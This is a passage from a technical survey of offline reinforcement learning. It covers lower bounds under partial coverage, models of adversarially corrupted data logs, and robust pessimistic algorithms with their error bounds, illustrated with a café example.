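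The environments of Wang and colleagues have so few states that a tabular learner would succeed if the log contained every state-action pair often enough. Their data must therefore leave out some pairs while still covering all directions of feature space, which raises the question of whether bounded density ratios would be enough for learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) reviews the answers. Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2021 that learning can remain intractable even if the all-policy concentrability coefficient is bounded and the function class contains the action values of every policy.

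Positive results need additional assumptions. Wenhao Zhan and colleagues obtained one in 2022 under single-policy coverage by assuming that the learner also has a class of functions containing the density ratio $w = d^{\tilde\pi}/\nu$, and by adding a regularizer to the objective. Weighting the records by $w$ gives the average Bellman error on the comparator's own visits, by the change of measure. The learner can compute this average for every candidate value function and every candidate ratio, and reject value functions for which it is far from zero. This test requires a reliable class of candidate ratios, but not Bellman completeness.

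### Four value functions and no safe choice

Bellman completeness is the other common addition. It removes the difficulty that Wang and colleagues describe, because the class then contains the correct regression target for each of its members. Liu and colleagues summarize when a polynomial number of records suffices under this assumption. Their summary includes the following cases, where $Q^\star$ denotes the optimal action values.

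| The class contains | The log covers | Bellman complete | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values of all policies | All policies | No | No |
| $Q^\star$ | All policies | Yes | Yes |
| Action values of policies in general | One good policy | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^\star$, linear functions only | One good policy | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^\star$, any kind of function | One good policy | Yes | No |

Liu and colleagues proved the result in the last row. In their construction, the class has only four functions and $C^\star$ is 2, yet the learner may need arbitrarily many records.

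Each episode has three steps. In the first, the learner chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state in a large group $W_A$. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability $1/2 + \Delta$ and leads to a random state in an equally large group $W_B$. In the second step, there is only one action, which pays nothing and leads from $W_A$ to a state $s_A$ and from $W_B$ to a state $s_B$. In the third, the learner chooses among $x$, $y$ and $z$:

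| Final action | Reward at $s_A$ | Reward at $s_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| $y$ | −2 | −2 |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |

Swapping the roles of $u$ and $v$, of $x$ and $y$, or of both produces four families of environments. Within each family, the environments differ in which middle states belong to which group. The log contains $u$ and $v$ equally often, but contains only $z$ in the third step. Each step is recorded separately, with no indication of which records came from the same episode.

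The optimal policy takes the first action with the higher reward, reaches $s_B$ and takes $z$, for an expected return of $3/2 + \Delta$. The log covers all of these steps. The other first action has an optimal value of $3/2$, only $\Delta$ less, because the best action at $s_A$ yields 1. But the learner cannot determine whether that action is $x$ or $y$, and a wrong guess loses 2, so its best choice at $s_A$ is $z$, which yields 0. The learner therefore loses $1 + \Delta$ if it picks the wrong first action, and half of this on average if it picks the first action at random.

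There are two ways to find out which first action leads to $W_B$. The learner can compare the rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records. Or it can look for a middle state that appears both in a first-step record and in a second-step record, which would link $u$ or $v$ to $s_A$ or $s_B$. By the logic of the birthday problem, this takes about the square root of the number of states. The value functions themselves give no clue, since every middle state has the value 1 in all four. To reach an expected gap of $\tau$, the learner needs at least on the order of

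$$\frac1\tau\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\; \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and $10^{12}$ states, the minimum is a million, and it grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks and $S$ grows.

In simpler offline problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ lowers the policy's value by about $\Delta$. Here it lowers the value by about 1, because $Q^\star$ measures value under optimal play afterwards, and the log lacks the information needed to play optimally at $s_A$. A pessimistic value function would assign 0 to $s_A$ and every state in $W_A$, and 1 to every state in $W_B$. But the class does not contain that function, and representing it would require knowing the groups. This problem does not arise in a linear MDP, because the Bellman update of a pessimistic value function is linear too.

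Recording whole episodes would solve this version of the problem, because an episode that begins with $u$ shows directly whether it ends at $s_A$ or $s_B$. Liu and colleagues extend the construction to logs of whole episodes, where the lower bound contains $\min\{2^H, \sqrt S, 1/\Delta^2\}$ divided by $\tau$ and a polynomial in $H$.

### Separating estimation from decision

The example shows that a learner can know $Q^\star$ almost exactly and still not know what to do. Liu and colleagues therefore split the gap into two parts. First, the learner uses the log to form a confidence set of plausible optimal value functions. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of environments whose optimal value function lies in it. If the learner draws its policy from a probability distribution $\rho$, let $g(\rho, M)$ be its expected gap to the optimal policy in environment $M$. Let $e(M)$ measure how poorly $M$ fits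 the confidence set: average the Bellman error of each plausible value function over the episodes of the optimal policy in $M$, add up the steps, square the sum and take the largest result. For a chosen constant $\gamma > 0$, the learner uses the $\rho$ that attains

$$\mathrm{Dec}_\gamma = \min_\rho \max_{M \in \mathcal M} \big( g(\rho, M) - \gamma\, e(M)\big).$$

In words, it minimizes its worst loss over the plausible environments, but gives less weight to environments that fit the confidence set poorly. If the true environment $M^\star$ is in the set, the expression in parentheses is at most $\mathrm{Dec}_\gamma$ for $M = M^\star$. Rearranging gives

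$$g(\rho, M^\star) \;\le\; \mathrm{Dec}_\gamma + \gamma\, e(M^\star).$$

Liu and colleagues call $\mathrm{Dec}_\gamma$ the *decision complexity* and $e(M^\star)$ the *estimation error*. The estimation error involves only the optimal policy's visits, so partial coverage is enough to control it under Bellman completeness. In the four families, the estimation error is at most $\Delta^2$ even if the learner has ruled out none of the four functions. But $\mathrm{Dec}_\gamma$ is then at least $1/2 - \gamma\Delta^2$, so it is small only if $\gamma$, which multiplies the estimation error, is about $1/(2\Delta^2)$ or more.

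This rule differs from a common form of pessimism, which selects the value function in the confidence set with the lowest optimal value and follows its policy. That approach is pessimistic about the value of the best policy, but not necessarily about the value of the policy it deploys. Suppose there is one state and two plausible value functions, the first assigning 1 to action $x$ and 0 to $y$, and the second assigning 0.49 to $x$ and 0.51 to $y$. The common approach selects the second function, since its best value is lower, and takes $y$, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. Maximizing the worst-case return would instead lead to $x$, which loses at most 0.02.

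Liu and colleagues give three conditions that limit the decision complexity and three that limit the estimation error, and any pair makes learning feasible. The estimation error is small with Bellman completeness, with a realizable density ratio, or with a low-rank structure in the Bellman errors combined with a special way of sampling the data. The decision complexity is limited if the best action beats the second best by at least $\Delta$ in every state. Combined with Bellman completeness and a well-chosen $\gamma$, this gives a gap of order

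$$\frac{H^{5/2}}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of records, $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidate value functions and $\mathcal G$ is a class that contains their Bellman updates. An action gap of 0.01 instead of 0.1 therefore requires 100 times as many records for the same guarantee.

With continuous actions, there is often no fixed gap in value between the best action and the next best. A second condition covers some of these cases by requiring the value to fall quickly enough as the action moves away from the best one.

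The third condition subtracts a penalty from the objective for departing from a reference policy. Small errors in the value function then cause only small changes in the policy, and achieving a gap of $\tau$ requires on the order of $1/\tau^2$ records instead of the $1/\tau^4$ in earlier work. Liu and colleagues use this setting to give the first such guarantee with general value functions for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm. However, the guarantee applies to return minus the penalty, so if the reference policy is poor, a policy can be nearly optimal by that measure and still earn much less reward than the best policy.

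## The loss that corrupted data make unavoidable

The guarantees for pessimistic learning assume that every record is genuine. The penalty shrinks as the number of records grows, and forged records count as much as genuine ones. The unavoidable loss in return from forgeries depends on what the adversary can see and change.

### Contamination models

| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary can do |
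|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | The true distribution, but not the sample | Mix in records from a distribution of its choice, so that they make up a share $\varepsilon$ on average |
| Strong contamination | The whole clean log | Replace any $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ records |
| Fixed states and actions | The whole clean log | Change the rewards and next states, or only the rewards, of $\varepsilon N$ records |
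| Whole trajectories | The whole clean log | Replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes |
| Corruption during collection | Each state and action as it occurs | Change rewards and next states by a total of $\zeta$ |

In the model Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each record comes from the true distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from the adversary's distribution otherwise. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that this adversary can only add outliers, whereas a strong one can also remove genuine records. Papers use these names inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the strong model's powers but link their model to Huber's, and Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, call the strong model by Huber's name.

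The café's log, which has ten records of rinsing a clogged machine, illustrates the difference. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%, and suppose every forged record shows a rinsed machine that stays clogged. In Huber's model, about ten forgeries are added to about ten genuine records. The learner then estimates that rinsing works half the time and has a value of 0.6 in the second hour, still more than the 0.4 for serving. A strong adversary instead replaces all ten genuine records with forgeries. The estimated value of rinsing is then 0.2, so the learned policy always serves and loses 0.3 per shift.

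*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares adversaries that have the same powers except that one sees the sample and the other commits to its changes beforehand. An algorithm that withstands the adversary that commits beforehand can be made to withstand the other by running it on a random part of a larger sample. The required sample grows at most polynomially, but the increase can be substantial. Suppose the data are uniform draws from an unknown subset of $m$ items, and the task is to estimate the size of that subset. If the adversary can only delete records, about $\sqrt m$ draws are enough when it cannot see them, but about $m$ are necessary when it can, up to logarithmic factors.

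The problem is easier when states and actions are uncorrupted, because the learner can then trust the log's count of each state-action pair. An adversary that can alter states or actions can make a poorly covered pair look well covered. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes uncorrupted states and actions for technical simplicity.

In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) let the adversary alter a share $\varepsilon$ of whole trajectories. This gives the adversary less freedom than altering the same share of individual records. A log of 1,000 three-hour shifts with one record per hour has 3,000 records. An adversary that can alter 1% of them could choose all 30 from the second hour and corrupt 3% of that hour's records. If it must instead choose ten whole shifts, it can alter only 1% of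 any hour's records. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study corrupted preferences between trajectories and likewise assume that the limit $\varepsilon$ holds at every step.

Ye and Yang consider an adversary that intervenes while the data are being collected. After the collector chooses an action, the adversary alters the reward and the next state before the collector sees them. Ye and Yang measure how much each intervention changes the expected reward plus the value of the next state, and add up these changes to get $\zeta$. Counting the records that differ from a clean log would make little sense, because the episode continues from the altered state. If each of 1,000 rewards is off by 0.01, then $\varepsilon$ is 100% but $\zeta$ is only 10. Changing ten of them by 1 instead gives the same $\zeta$ with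 an $\varepsilon$ of 1%.

### Why estimating a mean costs only about ε

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing a share $\varepsilon$ of them moves their average by at most $\varepsilon$. No estimator can do much better, even with unlimited data. Suppose the genuine data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 4%. Two such distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that differ by 0.10 overlap so much that there are contaminating distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ with

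$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal N(\mu_1,1) + \varepsilon\, Q_1 = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,1) + \varepsilon\, Q_2 .$$

The learner sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

Corrupted records can move the average further as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. With 10,000 independent coordinates of unit variance, a typical record lies at a distance of about $\sqrt d = 100$ from the mean. An adversary can place 4% of the records at that distance, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far from the mean, but together they move the average by 4.

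But they also raise the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 400. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers moves the average by $\Delta$, they must lie about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ away on average, which adds about $\varepsilon(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \Delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. The filtering method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe finds the direction with the largest variance, removes or downweights records that are extreme in that direction, and repeats until no direction has unusually large variance. Any outliers that remain can no longer move the average far.

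When the tails are as light as a normal distribution's and the covariance is the identity matrix, efficient algorithms achieve an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. If we assume only that the variance is bounded in every direction, the best possible error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Neither error depends on $d$, although the number of records needed to reach it does.

This works because each record contains all $d$ coordinates. An adversary that controls 4% of the records controls only 4% of the evidence about any direction.

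### Why the loss in a linear MDP grows with d

In a tabular MDP, each record is evidence about a single state-action pair. With $d$ pairs, at least one makes up no more than $1/d$ of the data. An adversary that can corrupt $\varepsilon N$ records can target only that pair and alter a share $d\varepsilon$ of its records. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a multi-task effect, because the learner must estimate $d$ separate means and the adversary can choose which one to attack.

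The proof uses two environments with the same transitions. The states form a tree, and the learner starts at the root. Above the bottom level, some actions move the learner further down and the others keep it in the same state. At the bottom, every action keeps it in the same state, so a policy that reaches a rewarding state-action pair there can repeat it until the episode ends. The tree is shallow enough to leave about half of the horizon for this.

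- In one environment, a particular pair at the bottom pays 1 with probability $d\varepsilon/2$, and every other pair pays nothing.
- The other environment is the same, except that the least-recorded pair pays 1 with probability $d\varepsilon$.

The least-recorded pair has about $N/d$ records. In the environment where this pair can yield a reward, about $d\varepsilon \times N/d = \varepsilon N$ of those records show one. The adversary can change all of these rewards to 0, which makes the log look as if it came from the other environment.

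Suppose a million records are spread equally over 100 pairs, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. Each pair has 10,000 records, and the adversary can alter 1,000 records in total. One pair gives a reward of 1 5% of the time, and the log records this correctly. Another gives a reward of 1 either never or 10% of the time, but in both cases its 10,000 records all show a reward of 0. Choosing the wrong pair loses 0.05 per step, and splitting the time equally between them loses 0.025 per step in either environment. Over the remaining steps, the loss adds up to order $dH\varepsilon$. The same adversary could move the average of all million rewards by at most 0.001.

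The theorem holds for any data distribution $\nu$, even one the learner designed without knowing the environment. It also holds if the adversary changes only rewards and plans its attack from $\nu$ without seeing the sample. So the factor $d$ comes from the adversary's ability to target one pair, not from its other powers in the strong model. A random fault that garbles 1% of the records regardless of their content would affect about 1% of each pair's records, and this argument would not apply.

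The two environments in the proof are not enough to give the theorem's probability of 3/4, because a learner that guesses between them is right half the time. If the rewarding pair could be any one of many rarely recorded pairs, a guess would usually be wrong, and the loss would still be of order $dH\varepsilon$.

Once $d$ reaches about $1/\varepsilon$, the bound is of order $H$, the largest possible loss. Suppose a problem has one state, one step and 200 actions, where one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. If each action makes up 0.5% of the log and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the adversary can set every reward of the good action to 0. Every reward in the log is then 0, so the learner finds the good action with probability 1/200.

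Extra assumptions can help, but not in every problem. Tran and colleagues assume that only $k$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the loss from corruption under partial coverage by $H^3\sqrt{k\kappa\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ is the relative condition number for the optimal policy, restricted to directions that involve few features. The bound does not contain $d$ explicitly, but in the example with 200 actions, $k$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 200, so $\sqrt{k\kappa\varepsilon}$ is 1.4 and the bound is vacuous. Sparsity helps more when a single record gives information about many features.

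Ye and Yang adapt the lower bound to corruption during data collection. Their bound is of order $d\zeta/n$ for $n$ episodes, even for an algorithm that knows $\zeta$. As with a fixed number of altered records, the unavoidable loss from a fixed $\zeta$ shrinks to zero as the log grows. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $dH\varepsilon$ for games between two players with opposite interests, where the gap measures how far the learned pair of strategies is from an equilibrium.

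The next section covers algorithms whose guarantees come close to these lower bounds.

### One log with two explanations

Not knowing $\varepsilon$ creates a further difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with two actions and a single step. Suppose a log has 10,000 records with rewards of 0 or 1. Only 1,000 of them concern action 1, and these have an average reward of 0.7. The other 9,000 concern action 2 and have an average of 0.5. There are two explanations:

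| | The log is clean | An adversary altered 4% of it |
|---|---|---|
| True mean reward of action 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| True mean reward of action 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Records changed | none | 400 rewards of action 1, from 0 to 1 |
| Loss from choosing action 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss from choosing action 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The 400 altered records make up 4% of the log but 40% of the records for action 1. They raise the number of that action's rewards equal to 1 from 300 to 700. Choosing either action loses 0.2 under one of the two explanations, and choosing at random with equal probabilities loses 0.1 on average under both. These losses would be the same if the log had ten million records in the same proportions.

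The number of genuine rewards varies by chance, so the adversary sometimes needs slightly more than 400 changes. Zhang and colleagues show that its budget is enough with probability at least 1/4. If the true mean were slightly above 0.3, the budget would almost always be enough.

### Why no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε

An algorithm is *consistent* on clean data if its gap goes to zero as a clean log grows. In the example, a consistent algorithm must choose action 1 with probability approaching 1, since the log may be clean. But it receives the same log when an adversary has altered 4% of the records, so it chooses action 1 then too and loses 0.2.

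A loss of 0.2 might seem acceptable for a log with 4% forgeries. But the adversary can do more damage with less if action 1 is rarer. Let action 1 make up a share $p$ of the log. The two explanations then give it true means of

$$\frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2p},$$

and trusting the log costs $\varepsilon/(2p)$ if the second is correct. When $p = \varepsilon$, the adversary can rewrite every record of action 1. The log shows an average reward of 1, the true mean is 0, and the loss is 1/2. This works for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, even 0.01%.

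In that environment action 2 is better, and it makes up nearly the whole log, so $\kappa = 1/(1-p)$, or about 1.0001. An algorithm that knows $\varepsilon$ can guarantee a small loss against a comparator covered this well. Therefore, without full coverage, no algorithm that does not know whether its data are clean or corrupted can both be consistent on all clean data and have a comparable guarantee on corrupted data. Nika and colleagues note that the same impossibility holds in two-player games.

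Even a learner that knows $\varepsilon$ cannot tell which explanation is correct. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, it can calculate that the genuine average could be as low as 0.3 for action 1 and about 0.46 for action 2. A pessimistic learner therefore chooses action 2. It loses nothing if the log is corrupted, but if the log is clean it loses 0.2 however large the log is, so it is not consistent. An upper bound on $\varepsilon$ is enough for this calculation, but a loose bound makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

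Full coverage avoids the contradiction because it rules out very rare actions. If every action makes up at least a share $\xi$ of the log, a learner that picks the action with the highest average can lose at most about $\varepsilon/\xi$ to the adversary, even if it doesn't know $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon/\xi$ is 0.4, so a loss of 0.2 is within the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' bound under uniform coverage has the same factor $\varepsilon/\xi$, and their algorithm doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ if its regression method doesn't.

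### Estimates adapt more easily than confidence intervals

A related problem appears in ordinary statistics. The median of $n$ contaminated normal samples is within about $1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon$ of the true mean. One can compute the median without knowing $\varepsilon$, but bounding its error requires $\varepsilon$. Pessimism requires such a bound because its penalty must be at least as large as the error.

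*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that a valid confidence interval for a normal mean must be exponentially wider when $\varepsilon$ is unknown than when it is known. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that this is because contamination can make normal data with mean zero statistically indistinguishable from normal data with a different mean. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds a similar difference for counts of successes, which are closer to the 0-or-1 rewards in the example.

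Some forms of contamination do not cause this loss. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies linear regression in which an unknown share of the noise terms is corrupted. It constructs intervals for individual coefficients whose length is of order $1/\big(\sqrt n\,(1-\varepsilon)\big)$, the same as if $\varepsilon$ were known. In Huber's model, contaminated noise comes from the same distribution whatever the features are. If this held in the example with two actions, the corruption would distort both actions' rewards in the same way and largely cancel out when they are compared. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues can instead concentrate the corruption on the rarer action.

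### What fresh samples change

However large the existing log were, it could not show whether action 1 has a mean reward of 0.3 or 0.7, but an online learner can run new trials of that action. If those trials are trustworthy, 25 of them are enough to tell the two means apart with an error probability below 2%, by checking whether most of the rewards are 1.

Fresh samples help even if the adversary keeps altering 4% of them. Suppose the learner tries each action 5,000 times. The adversary can alter 400 records, which is at most 8% of the records for action 1. This can raise action 1's apparent mean from 0.3 to at most 0.38, which is below 0.5, so the learner correctly chooses action 2. More generally, picking the action with the higher average loses at most 0.08, apart from sampling error. This rule does not use $\varepsilon$, and its loss goes to zero on clean data. The offline construction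 fails here because it relies on action 1 being rare.

Even with equal sampling, the possible loss grows with the size of the problem. With $A$ actions, the same calculation gives a possible loss of $A\varepsilon$. The best lower bound that Zhang and colleagues knew for online learning was of order $H\varepsilon$, without the factor $d$, but no algorithm matched it without additional help. One earlier algorithm achieved a gap of order $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$ for any unknown $\varepsilon$, given an exploration policy that covers the comparator. Without such a policy, the best known method also did not require the value of $\varepsilon$, but it tolerated only a corrupted share of order $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. Ignoring constants, this is 1% for 10,000 episodes and 0.1% for a million.

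Adapting online to an unknown corruption level also adds regret. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests an algorithm for one-step decisions under a resource budget that uses a grid of possible corruption levels instead of being told the true one. In simulations with 80,000 rounds and four levels of corruption, corruption always raised its regret less than that of a policy with no protection. But its regret on clean data was noticeably higher, because it still has to compare the levels in the grid.

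## Algorithms that tolerate corrupted data and their error bounds

A single forged reward can move a least-squares estimate arbitrarily far if rewards are unbounded. Robust algorithms limit the influence of any small group of records, and pessimistic ones also enlarge their penalties to account for corruption. When the data cover every direction of feature space, the best of these algorithms keep the loss from corruption proportional to the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as in the lower bound of order $dH\varepsilon$. Under partial coverage, most guarantees are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is ten times as large as $\varepsilon$ when 1% of the records are false.

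### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues modify pessimistic value iteration by replacing least squares with an outlier-robust regression method and subtracting a larger bonus. The regression returns a weight vector $\hat w_h$ for each step. They also split the $N$ records at random into $H$ batches, one for each step. The random split keeps the share of forged records in each batch near $\varepsilon$, even if the adversary concentrated on one kind of record.

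The theorems treat the regression method as an *oracle*, which means that they assume an error guarantee and leave the choice of method open. Let $m = N/H$ be the size of a batch, $w_h$ the correct weight vector and $\gamma = \sigma + H$ a limit on the noise in the targets, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards. Up to constants that depend on the failure probability, the oracle must satisfy

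$$\|\hat w_h - w_h\| \le \frac{\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{poly}(d)}}{\xi\sqrt m} + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{\xi} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\phi^\top(\hat w_h - w_h))^2\big] \le \frac{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{m} + \gamma^2\varepsilon .$$

The left bound limits the error in the weights but requires uniform coverage $\xi$. Without coverage, the right bound still holds, but it limits only the average squared prediction error over the clean data distribution. Methods from robust statistics provide guarantees of this kind, and a better method would directly improve the final bounds.

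### The guarantee with uniform coverage

If the data cover every direction, the algorithm can set the bonus to zero, and the gap is at most $2H$ times the largest error in the weights. The corruption term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is, as stated earlier, of order

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2\varepsilon}{\xi}.$$

This bound appears to contain an unnecessary factor of $H$. Random splitting keeps the contaminated share of each batch near $\varepsilon$, so multiplying the oracle's corruption error by $2H$ gives only $(\sigma+H)H\varepsilon/\xi$. Nika and colleagues prove a bound with this smaller factor for two-player games.

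Without a bonus, the algorithm needs $\varepsilon$ as an input only if its regression method does. Both robust regression methods that Nika and colleagues use require it.

The café's log has $\xi = 0.01$ in the four-feature model. With noiseless rewards and the constant set to 1, the corruption term is $2{,}700\,\varepsilon$, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 3 once more than about 0.11% of the log is false, or roughly one record in a thousand. Forging all ten records of rinsing a clogged machine reduces the café's reward by 0.3 per shift, while the bound for the same attack is 27.

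### The guarantee with partial coverage

When only a comparator policy is well covered, the algorithm needs a bonus that is at least as large as the prediction error. The learner must compute it from corrupted data. Zhang and colleagues use the matrix

$$\Lambda_h = \frac35\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_i\phi_i^\top + (\varepsilon+\lambda)I\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is of order $dH\log(N/\delta)/N$. The corruption part of their bonus is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

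$$\big((\sigma+H) + 2H\sqrt d\,\big)\sqrt\varepsilon\;\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}} .$$

The comparator's average feature norm is at most $\sqrt{5d\kappa}$, so summing over $H$ steps gives the theorem: for every comparator with finite $\kappa$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)\sqrt{H^3\kappa}\;\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\sqrt N} + \big((\sigma+H)H + H^2\sqrt d\,\big)\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}.$$

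More data shrinks the $\sqrt N$ term toward zero but does not affect the $\varepsilon$ term. The algorithm doesn't need $\kappa$ as an input, but it does need $\varepsilon$ or a good upper bound on it. The previous section showed that no algorithm can avoid this requirement and still be consistent on clean data.

In the corruption part, the term $(\sigma+H)H$ comes from the oracle's error, and the term $H^2\sqrt d$ arises because the adversary can also forge states and actions, which distorts the learner's estimate of its coverage. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, forging a share $\varepsilon$ of them changes the second-moment matrix by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction. Adding $\varepsilon I$ to the matrix compensates for this, but the correct weight vector can have length up to $H\sqrt d$, so the added $\varepsilon I$ can increase the squared error that the bonus must cover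 by as much as order $\varepsilon H^2 d$.

For the café's best policy, with $d = 4$ and $\kappa \approx 17$, this bound exceeds 3 once more than about 0.02% of the records are false, again with the constant set to 1. A log of 1,000 records would therefore have to contain no false records to keep the bound from exceeding 3. Such a theorem is useful because it shows how the bound scales. For instance, four times as many false records only double it.

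### Two bonuses for the same error

The square root arises from the way the proof bounds the effect of forged records. Suppose for a moment that states and actions are genuine and that each forgery changes a regression target by at most $H$. Let $y_i$ be the change to record $i$, which is zero for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. Ordinary ridge regression, with $\Lambda$ now denoting the plain second-moment matrix plus a small multiple of the identity, then shifts its prediction at $\phi$ by

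$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \big(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i\big)\,y_i .$$

Replacing every factor $|\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i|$ in this sum with its largest possible value gives the bound $H\varepsilon\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-2}\phi}$, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead gives $H\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues used the bonus linear in $\varepsilon$ for online learning in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues introduced the bonus proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

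In the tabular case, the linear bonus is $H\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)$ and the square-root bonus is $H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu(s,a)}$. With $H = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, they compare as follows:

| Share of the log | Linear bonus | Square-root bonus | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The linear bonus is exact when the pair makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the log, and much too large when it makes up less. The square-root bonus is too large in both cases but grows more slowly.

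Zhang and colleagues simulated the same comparison with a million records, 1% contamination and three-dimensional Gaussian features. They kept the variance at 1 in two directions and shrank the variance in the third, $\lambda_{\min}$, toward zero. They averaged both bonuses over 1,000 test vectors from the same distribution. The linear bonus stayed close to the largest possible shift while coverage was good, then rose steeply. The square-root bonus started too high but barely changed.

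A short calculation reproduces this pattern. Ignoring regularization, the root-mean-square size of the square-root bonus is $\sqrt{\varepsilon d} \approx 0.17$ for every $\lambda_{\min}$, because the test vectors have the same distribution as the data. The linear bonus has size $\varepsilon\sqrt{2 + 1/\lambda_{\min}}$, which is about 0.017 at $\lambda_{\min} = 1$ and exceeds the square-root bonus once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below about 0.003. If the third direction almost never occurs, collecting more data increases the linear bonus, and so worsens the guarantee, until regularization stops the growth.

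Neither bonus is tight everywhere. If the states and actions are genuine, the learner could compute the largest possible shift directly by adding up the $\varepsilon m$ largest values of $|\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_i|$ across the records and multiplying by $H/m$. The result is never larger than either bonus. This calculation does not work if the adversary can also forge the features it uses.

### Weighting records by their uncertainty

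Ye and Yang keep least-squares regression but give less weight to records in poorly covered directions, where a false reward does the most damage. In the linear case, the squared error of record $i$ is divided by

$$q_i = \max\Big\{1,\; \frac1\alpha\,\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}\Big\}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_j \frac{\phi_j\phi_j^\top}{q_j},$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter that the learner chooses. For general function classes, they replace the norm with the largest value, over pairs of candidate functions $f$ and $f'$, of

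$$\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/q_j}},$$

where $z_i$ is the state-action pair in record $i$. This ratio is large if two functions can nearly agree on the log as a whole and still disagree about $z_i$.

Each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm finds them by iteration. It starts with every $q_i = 1$, computes the uncertainties, updates the weights, and repeats until no $q_i$ more than doubles in a round. The process must stop because the weights only increase and have an upper limit. A solution accurate to within a factor of 2 is enough for the theorem.

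In the four-feature café with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the ten records of rinsing a clogged machine get $q = 3.0$ in the first round and 4.8 in the second, where the iteration stops. These ten records now count as about two, the fifty records of rinsing a clean machine count as about thirty, and the records of serving keep their full weight. All records of a pair receive the same weight, so the estimated averages hardly change here, but the bonus for rinsing a clogged machine rises from $0.30\beta$ to $0.57\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. When several actions share features, the weighting also changes the estimates, because well-covered records have more influence on the shared weights.

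To see why this controls corruption, let $\zeta_i$ be the change to the expected target of record $i$, let $\zeta$ be the total size of these changes in a one-step problem, and let $\Delta w$ be the error in the weights. The contribution of corruption to the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\sum_i \frac{|\phi_i^\top\Delta w|\,|\zeta_i|}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{\|\phi_i\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}}{q_i}\,|\zeta_i|\,\|\Delta w\|_\Lambda \;\le\; \alpha\zeta\,\|\Delta w\|_\Lambda .$$

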